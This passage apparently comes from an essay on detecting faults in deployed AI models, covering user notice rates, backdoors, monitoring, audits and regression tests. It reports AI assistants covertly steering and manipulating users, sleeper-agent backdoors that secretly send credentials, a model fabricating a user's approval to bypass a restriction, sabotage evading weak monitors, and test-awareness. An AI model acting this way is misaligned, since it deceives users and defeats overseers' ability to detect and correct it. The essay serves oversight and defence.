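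A weak bias can do more harm than a strong one if it lasts longer. At these rates, hidden steering that ran for a month would redirect about four times as many purchases as open steering that a company stopped after three days.

The assistants' methods help explain why so few people noticed. Steering worked best when the assistant added warnings about the other books or described them in a few dull words. A reader who sees a dull description can't tell that the assistant could have written a better one.

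People also rated their experience with the assistant that steered them 4.16 out of 5, the same as with the neutral assistant and higher than the 3.85 for the search page. An A/B test based on satisfaction would not have detected the steering. Most people did not change their minds when the researchers told them which books were sponsored. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and 38% of those who had met open steering kept it before the explanation, compared with 32% after. Someone who is content with a purchase has little reason to complain, so users may rarely report this kind of fault either.

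The results suggest that asking "Which product did it push?" on a feedback form would give engineers more useful evidence than asking "Did it seem biased?" Users' yes-or-no answers about bias were nearly the same after hidden steering as after using the neutral assistant, but those who reported bias after hidden steering were much better at naming the sponsored books.

### When nobody asks about bias

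Salvi and colleagues asked every participant about bias. No one asks users of a deployed model, so fewer would probably think of it, and even fewer would write to the company about it.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed it with a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden aim, or an agent with both a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics. The researchers collected general feedback but did not ask about hidden motives, so they recorded only the suspicions that participants volunteered.

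| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: mentioned a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: mentioned a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The neutral agent provides a proper baseline, and almost nobody who used it volunteered a suspicion. But each group had only about 39 people, so 13.2% and 28.9% represent about five and eleven people. The paper's abstract gives a different figure, 35.8%, for harmful switches about money with the neutral agent, though the gap remains large. At least three-quarters of every manipulated group called the agent helpful.

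In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Ten of the assistant's 28 messages contained a scripted manipulation, such as hollow flattery, a false claim to human experience or a lopsided comparison of two hotels. Participants could use a button to flag any message they thought was manipulative, which is closer to how users report faults in a real product.

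The 30 people in the control group, who got no help in spotting these messages, flagged 3.7% of them, or about 11 out of 300. They followed the assistant's lead in 71.7% of the decisions it tried to steer, and half the group chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative.

The 3.7% is closer to the notice rate multiplied by the report rate than to a pure notice rate, because someone may notice a manipulation and not flag it. The 71.7% is harder to interpret, because the control group got no warnings but used the same manipulative assistant as everyone else, and people also accept many suggestions from honest assistants.

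In two older experiments, a much larger share of people noticed the influence. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues asked people to make an imaginary choice between two products with help from a GPT-4 shopping assistant that favoured one of them. In a survey afterwards, about 61% said that the assistant had tried to influence them. Favouritism is easier to notice with two products than with thousands of books. The experiment also had no honest assistant for comparison, so some of the 61% may have been suspicious of shopping assistants in general.

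Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 American Democrats and Republicans discuss obscure political topics and a city budget with a version of GPT-3.5 instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. The biased versions often moved people's opinions in the direction of the bias, even when they supported the other party. Of those who used a biased version, 54% said that it was probably or definitely biased. This figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for the neutral version, because many people may believe that every chatbot has a political bias.

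Noticing the bias did little to protect people in either experiment. Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36% of participants would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured it. The effect was smaller among people who noticed the steering, but still significant. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between people who recognised the bias and people who didn't, though they warn that their sample may have been too small to detect one. Noticing is still valuable in a staged rollout, because someone who sees the steering can report it even if they buy the product anyway.

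### Insecure code in 2023

Professionals can miss faults in their own field. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, when AI coding tools were still new. An attacker can "poison" such a tool by planting insecure examples in its training data, so that it suggests insecure code in certain situations. Each developer did three programming tasks, which involved encryption, a database query and an internet address lookup. Some used a poisoned tool that wrote code on request, like ChatGPT, some used a poisoned tool that completed code as they typed, and the rest used no AI tool.

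Developers who used the ChatGPT-like tool accepted poisoned code in 70% to 90% of cases and wrote vulnerable programs in 70% to 100% of tasks. They were also more likely to write insecure code than developers who worked without AI. Developers who used the completion tool wrote vulnerable programs in 30% to 80% of tasks.

Accepting the code is only indirect evidence that a developer missed the weakness, but a developer who had recognised it would presumably have rejected the code. With about ten people in each group, the percentages are rough. The tools are also long out of date, and a developer can now ask a second model to review the code, as Anthropic did with the idle-session bug. But developers now hand over whole tasks and probably read less of the code themselves.

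### How far the results carry over

Most participants in these experiments used the assistant only briefly. The book experiment took a median of about 11 minutes, so nobody in it had the chance to become suspicious over several weeks of use.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated use helps people notice that an assistant is unreliable. Participants answered 30 difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an assistant. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the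 helpful one did no better, at 38%.

Five conversations are very few, but the result suggests that practice doesn't help much if people never learn whether the answers were right, as often happens with legal advice.

Many real users have an advantage over these participants because they remember the previous version. This may be one reason ChatGPT's users recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days, whereas participants in *AI Watchdog* flagged only 4% of the flattering messages. GPT-4o's flattery was also more extreme than a compliment on someone's taste in hotels, and its users could compare their experiences online.

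But experience with a good version can also make people trust a bad one. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 24 participants each had five conversations with an assistant. It was right in the first four and argued for a wrong answer in the fifth, but still moved participants significantly towards that answer. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a regression, but none gave people a sound assistant for weeks and then replaced it with a faulty one without telling them.

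The study setting could bias the results in either direction. Participants may be more suspicious than ordinary users because they know researchers sometimes deceive them. They may also be less careful because little depends on their answers.

### Do warnings help?

A company could try to raise the notice rate by warning users. In the book experiment, one group was told at the start that the assistant would promote some books, and those books were labelled. This group reported bias more often, but 55.5% of them still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than the 61.2% of people who got no warning. The 39.9% who reported bias may understate how many knew about the promotion, because some may not have thought of labelled promotion as bias.

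More specific warnings had a larger effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim. For some, software labelled the manipulative messages, highlighted the wording and explained what the assistant might be trying to achieve. The beliefs of people who saw these labels moved 78% less towards the assistant's aim than those of people who didn't, and they rated its advice as more biased.

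In an earlier trial with 12 people, one participant felt that the assistant was "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and said that the labels made this clearer. OpenAI's testers may have had the same difficulty in April 2025, when some felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. In the trial, noticing also depended on the strength of the manipulation. Several people saw through the first version of the assistant without labels, so Smith and colleagues made it subtler for the main experiment.

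Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared warnings given before a conversation with warnings given during it. People who had read about the kinds of manipulation beforehand flagged about 10% of the manipulative messages, compared with 3.7% in the control group, but that difference could be due to chance. Dismissible warnings during the conversation reduced how often people followed the assistant on steered decisions, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Making people write a reply to each warning worked no better.

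The people who could dismiss the warnings flagged only 4.3% of the manipulative messages, although they resisted more of them. They may have seen no point in flagging a message the software had already picked out. If so, automatic warnings could protect users but reduce the number of reports a company receives.

Specific warnings do little to help find an unknown fault, because the software can only warn about kinds of manipulation it can already recognise. A company with such software could run it directly on the model's answers. Neither experiment included an honest assistant, so we also don't know how often the warnings would make people distrust good advice.

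### Can a few experts make up for everyone else?

A low average notice rate matters less if a few people are much more alert than the rest. Suppose a fault affects a million users, and one in every thousand is an expert who knows what the answers should look like:

| | Ordinary users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number affected | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Notice rate | 1% | 60% |
| Report rate | 2% | 50% |
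| Reports | About 200 | 300 |

The experts are 0.1% of the users but send 60% of the reports. If a company assumed that everyone who noticed would report at the ordinary rate of 2%, it would expect about 212 reports instead of 500.

Individuals paying close attention have found several real faults. The user Lentils spotted the change in GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort, and another user, johnzfitch, traced the missing settings in Codex. OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins in its models' output because one safety researcher had noticed a few.

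Users who notice faults are hard to identify in advance. In *AI Watchdog*, participants who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more of the manipulative messages, but their scores explained only about 4% of the variation in flagging. Professional knowledge isn't enough either, since Oh and colleagues found high acceptance rates in a study where two-fifths of the developers were security experts. Those developers were trying to finish a task, and testers looking for faults might have done better. A company could recruit people whose earlier reports turned out to be right.

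The experts also have to be in the cohort. With one expert per thousand users, a first stage of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none. Even when a million users are affected, the company could overlook the 300 expert reports. If one user in a thousand wrongly reported bias, the company would also receive 1,000 mistaken complaints. Experts' reports are likely to be more specific, but that helps only if somebody reads them.

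Some faults would escape the experts no matter how many there were. A model that encourages lonely people to depend on it may behave well with a psychologist who uses it to write lecture notes. A fault with a rare trigger may never appear in an expert's conversations. Experts also can't recognise a wrong answer to a question they can't answer or check themselves.

Other faults are too slight to show in one person's conversations. A travel agent who suspected the hotel-chain bias described earlier (55% instead of 50%) would need to record nearly 800 recommendations to have an 80% chance of showing that it was real.

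## Finding faults that nobody reports

A bias in hotel recommendations appears every day, so someone who counts the recommendations for long enough can find it, but a fault with a rare trigger may never occur in the cohort.

Suppose a backdoor acts on one request in ten million. A stage of one million requests has about a 10% chance of including even one of them. If 15% of affected users notice, which is roughly the share who reported bias after hidden steering in the book experiment, and 1% of those tell the company, the number of reports to expect is:

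> 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 15% × 1% = 0.00015

Making the stage bigger helps very slowly:

| Requests in the stage | Chance that the trigger occurs at all | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 0.00015 |
| 30 million | 95% | 0.0045 |
| 20 billion | Almost certain | 3 |

The company would therefore need about 20 billion requests for a 95% chance of hearing about the backdoor even once.

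These figures also assume that the trigger appears at random, which may not be true of a planted one. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to be helpful in tests but harmful in a particular context, such as when the system prompt gives a certain year. These models pass standard safety evaluations. If the trigger is next year's date and the company finishes its rollout in December, no one in the cohort will encounter it, regardless of the cohort's size or the length of the soak period.

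Even when the trigger occurs, the user may see no sign of it. *SilentCall* (2026) built an agent that gave the same reply with or without the trigger. When the trigger was present, the agent also sent login credentials to an outsider in a separate action. A user who read the whole reply would have had no reason to complain.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

A company can also hide a change from its users on purpose. Most of Fable 5's safeguards were visible when it launched in June 2026, but its limits on helping people build advanced AI models would "not be visible to the user", according to the original system card (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

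The public learned of the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 from its system card rather than from the model's answers. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a backlash began within hours of the release, after people spotted the paragraph disclosing the limits in the 319-page document. Critics called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and reversed it within two days, and flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model.

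That was too soon to test whether users would have noticed the limits by themselves. They might have missed them, because a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary mediocre one, and few people would suspect a cause they had never heard of. But the limits applied to a small group of experts. If the affected organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, the limits would have affected about 30% or more of their requests. AI developers also often run their own benchmarks, and some might have noticed that Fable 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at most programming but barely better at building AI models.

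Anthropic said it hid the limits because it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so launch sooner, with very few false positives (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). That may be true, but hiding a limit also prevents the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. A researcher whose harmless request triggered the limit would have got a worse answer and had no reason to appeal.

### Running fixed prompts all the time

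Users can't be relied on to report these faults, so a company needs checks that work even when nobody notices a problem. The simplest is to send the same prompts to the production system every few hours and see whether the answers change.

Leshin and colleagues built a system that makes 800 short requests in each round. It converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and measures how far the new set is from a baseline set. To test whether chance could explain the distance, it shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and measures again each time. It also combines the evidence across rounds, accounting for the repeated checks.

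They tested it by secretly changing a model they hosted themselves. It detected a switch to a different model family, a new version, new serving software or less precise arithmetic in the first round after the change. It took 18 rounds to detect a small change in the setting that controls randomness.

Far fewer requests can be enough. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which a model has two almost equally likely first tokens. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to make it give only one of them. The researchers tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, with up to five prompts each, and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one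 model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

This kind of check can hint at a backdoor even when the trigger isn't used. Retraining usually alters weights throughout a model, so it can shift the answer to an unrelated prompt. In earlier experiments, Chauvin and colleagues could often detect a single step of retraining from the probabilities the model gave for what came after the letter "x". If those probabilities change when nobody was supposed to have altered the model, the company should find out why.

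But the check only detects changes from a baseline, so it would miss a backdoor that was already there when the company took the baseline. A release changes the answers, so it sets off the alarm whether or not anything is wrong. The check is most useful between releases, when the answers should stay the same. It also doesn't show whether a change is for better or worse, so the company needs a second set of fixed prompts with known right answers, like the evaluations that Anthropic, after its faults of 2025, promised to run continuously. And prompts sent straight to the model would miss faults in a tool, such as Claude Code's idle-session bug.

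### Comparing two endpoints

A company can look for faults without relying on past results by comparing two systems that should be identical today. It keeps a reference copy of the model on machines it trusts, sends the same prompts to that copy and to a production server, and tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

*DiFR* (2025) describes two such tests. One compares the full text of the answers, character by character or token by token. The other takes one answer from the production endpoint and typically 100 from the reference model, then ranks the production answer among them by the probability the reference model assigns to each. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. If the production answers consistently rank among the less likely ones, something differs between production and the reference.

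In November 2025 Leshin and colleagues compared several companies that hosted the same open model, Kimi K2, and could tell the hosts apart by their answers. They detected a change in almost every round on DeepInfra's endpoint, but in none on the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's maker.

A fault that affects only some requests is harder to catch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a dishonest provider that saves money by sending part of its traffic to another model while still passing audits. An accidental routing error looks the same from outside. Early in Anthropic's 2025 routing error, too few test requests would have reached the wrong servers to change the overall result. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by testing each group of servers separately, but a customer can't do that. Comparing two copies of a model also can't reveal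 a fault that both share.

### Checking the weights and the system prompt

The company can check the files directly instead of inferring from answers that something has changed. When it approves a release, it computes a checksum for the weights and another for the system prompt. A checksum is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Each server recomputes both checksums before it starts work, and does not start if either differs from the original.

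System prompts need this as much as weights do, because they are easy to edit. Three times in 2025, Grok users on X got a modified system prompt. According to Chauvin and colleagues' earlier paper, xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. If servers accepted only prompts that two people had approved, it would be much harder for a rogue employee to cause such an incident.

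A matching checksum doesn't prove that the server runs the model correctly. The bug that made Anthropic's software drop the most probable token didn't change the weights. To catch such bugs, engineers can rerun a sample of real answers on a trusted copy. If both copies use the same random seed, they should choose nearly the same tokens. *DiFR* argues that this makes it much harder for a difference to go undetected than comparing two sets of independent answers does.

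Customers can't inspect the files, so they would need proof from the company that a particular model wrote a particular answer. A full mathematical proof still takes too long to produce for everyday use. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that needs several minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion parameters. Methods that need less computation exist, but they work only if the company cooperates.

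These checks confirm only that the company is serving the model it approved. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed them, and so would a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data.

### Analysing traffic without reading everyone's conversations

Some faults appear only in real use, so the company has to examine real conversations. To avoid having staff read them, it can use a model to remove names and other identifying details, summarise each conversation and label anything odd. Software then groups similar summaries. Engineers see only groups large enough to hide any one person, along with how many conversations in each group came from each version of the model.

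The best recent figures come from Anthropic's internal traffic, where privacy was less of an obstacle. Anthropic monitored most of this traffic while staff tried out Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, so the figures cover staff use and test runs, not customers' chats. The Anthropic system card reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model got around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, which the user might never have discovered, it invented a message in which the user approved a change to an experiment, then made the change. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term deception.

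Rare faults of this sort are easier to see when the company pools them. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary hospital that uses one model for discharge summaries, notes of appointments and instructions for patients. In each task the model occasionally leaves something out, but too seldom for anyone to see a pattern. All three tasks depend on summarising, and when the hospital counts the omissions together, it finds that they happen when the input is very long. The paper is a proposal without results, but a company with thousands of kinds of use could apply the same idea.

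The privacy protection makes rare faults slower to find. If engineers see only groups of at least 100 similar conversations, they won't see a backdoor that acts once in ten million requests until the company has handled about a billion. The company can make an exception for a few severe events, such as an agent sending credentials to an unknown address, and have software alert engineers the first time one occurs.

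The monitoring model can also miss the behavior it is meant to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute instructed Mythos 5 to carry out harmful side tasks during ordinary work. A weak monitor that saw only the model's actions was little better than chance at detecting the sabotage. A stronger monitor did much better but still failed in some cases.

### Auditing for hidden behaviour

In an audit, the company looks for bad behaviour before users encounter it. For Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote about 1,450 scenarios, including attempts at misuse, routine work and chances to undermine the company. Two investigator models each ran every scenario, inventing users, documents and tools as they went, for a total of about 2,900 sessions. Another model scored the results on several dozen measures, such as whether Mythos 5 deceived users or claimed that unfinished work was done. Mythos 5 scored about the same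 as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

An audit like this covers many more unpleasant situations than a cohort of ordinary customers would, but far fewer requests. Even if the sessions contained 100,000 requests in total, they would have only about a 1% chance of including a random one-in-ten-million trigger. Anthropic also tested mostly Mythos 5 rather than the public product, so most of the audit could not have detected limits that existed only in Fable 5.

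A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of that suspicion, the model's behaviour didn't change dramatically, which is fairly reassuring. A small test could also miss a model that misbehaves very rarely. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to perform a harmless action 1% of the time and sampled it 4,000 times in each of several setups. It never performed the action except when the researchers helped it to choose at random, which allowed it to act rarely.

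Auditors who have a model's weights can examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes that could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the examples used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their score as above 99%, meaning that a triggered input nearly always got a higher reading than a normal one.

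That result is impressive, but a live system would need a more accurate probe. If a probe wrongly flagged one normal request in 1,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real use of a one-in-ten-million backdoor. It would be better to use its flags to start a second, slower check than to alert an engineer.

Microsoft's scanner searches the model itself for a trigger, without knowing what the trigger is or what it does. The same review reports these results for backdoors that produce a fixed output:

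| Models scanned | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a planted backdoor | 41 | 36 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The scanner missed about one backdoored model in eight. It raised no false alarms on thirteen clean models, but that is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would still raise none about one time in 18. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner was also tried on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, where the output varies, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them but not all.

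Sometimes an audit finds phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that for a model with a trigger word about deployment, the method put phrases about deployment at the top of its list, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would still know where to look next, and might reasonably hold the release back in the meantime.

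Researchers planted the backdoors in all these test models, so they knew how many there were to find. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for commercial models, because nobody knows how many backdoors they contain.

### Turning a complaint into a permanent test

Once anyone does find a fault, whether by complaint or by audit, the company should never have to depend on luck to find it again. Lee, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFITE*, describe a system that IBM released in March 2026 for keeping such faults on file. It works like this:

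1. A user gives an answer a thumbs-down.
2. An expert in the subject decides whether the answer was really wrong.
3. If it was, the expert looks for an existing issue that describes the same behaviour, and opens a new one if there is none.
4. The expert writes several tests for the issue. Each has a prompt, instructions for marking the answer and, where possible, a correct answer to compare it with.
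5. Whenever a new model arrives, the system runs the tests, and several judge models mark each answer as a pass or a fail. A person can overrule them.
6. Engineers compare the results with those of earlier models.

Step 4 matters because a model can easily pass a single test by accident. If a user complains that the model got the area of a triangle wrong, the expert should add tests with other shapes and harder numbers. Otherwise, the next model may get that one triangle right and still be bad at geometry.

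In a demonstration, Lee and colleagues ran 110 tests, covering 20 issues, on four of Meta's Llama models. The 3.2 model failed all six reasoning tests, while the older 3.1 model passed two-thirds of them. But the 3.2 model was less than half the size, so this was more a comparison of two products than a regression in one. The paper's overall pass rates don't match its figures for individual subjects, and one of the models tested was also a judge. The demonstration is therefore better evidence that the process works than that any model is better than another.

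GRAFITE tests a model's answers to prompts, which works for catching wrong facts and bad arithmetic. Other faults in this history would need different tests. A test for the idle-session bug has to open Claude Code, have it make an edit, wait more than an hour and then ask it why it made the edit. A test for the language switch in Codex has to run many times, and a test for the goblin fault has to count mentions of goblins across thousands of answers.

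Tests also become less reliable as they age. If developers train on the prompts, a model may learn the right answers to them and still have the underlying fault. Lee and colleagues recommend writing tests that the developers can't see, and the company should add new examples from time to time.

### False and coordinated reports

The expert in step 2 also protects the system against false reports, which some people might send deliberately. A rival could try to delay a launch, fans of an old model could try to get it back, and an attacker could try to get a safeguard loosened. People could also organise praise for a model they like.

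In the earlier example of a company with 200 complaints on a normal day, 1,000 people who agreed to complain on the same morning would produce the same spike as the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error. Several precautions make such a campaign less effective:

- **Ask for evidence the user can't easily invent.** Software can attach a record of the session, and engineers can check that the answer in it came from the company's own servers.
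- **Count accounts, not messages.** One angry person with a script should count once. A burst of reports from new accounts with similar wording deserves a closer look.
- **Compare random groups.** If users don't know which version they have, a campaign can't aim at the new one. With 1% of users on the new version, about ten of the 1,000 campaigners would have it and 990 would not. They would raise the complaint rate in both groups by about the same amount, so the difference between the groups would still reflect the model.
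- **Reproduce the fault before changing the model.** A thousand reports can decide what engineers look at first, but a repeatable test should decide what they fix.
- **Keep raw votes out of training.** If votes feed straight into a reward, as they did for GPT-4o, a campaign could change the model's behaviour without any engineer agreeing to it. A company that does use votes can cap the influence of each account and draw on a random sample of users.

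A session record doesn't prove a fault, because someone can coax a model into a terrible answer and then submit only the last message. Engineers therefore need the whole conversation, if the user consents, and should replay it on both versions.

The hardest case is a single report of severe harm, which ought to pause a stage by itself. People could exploit this rule with false reports, but a pause delays the rollout by perhaps a day while someone checks the record, and ignoring a true report could be far worse, so it makes sense to accept a few wasted days. If the same accounts keep sending severe reports that turn out to be false, the company can stop pausing a stage on their reports alone.

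Engineers should also hesitate to dismiss complaints just because they are coordinated. People who run into a real fault find each other online, copy each other's wording and urge others to report it.
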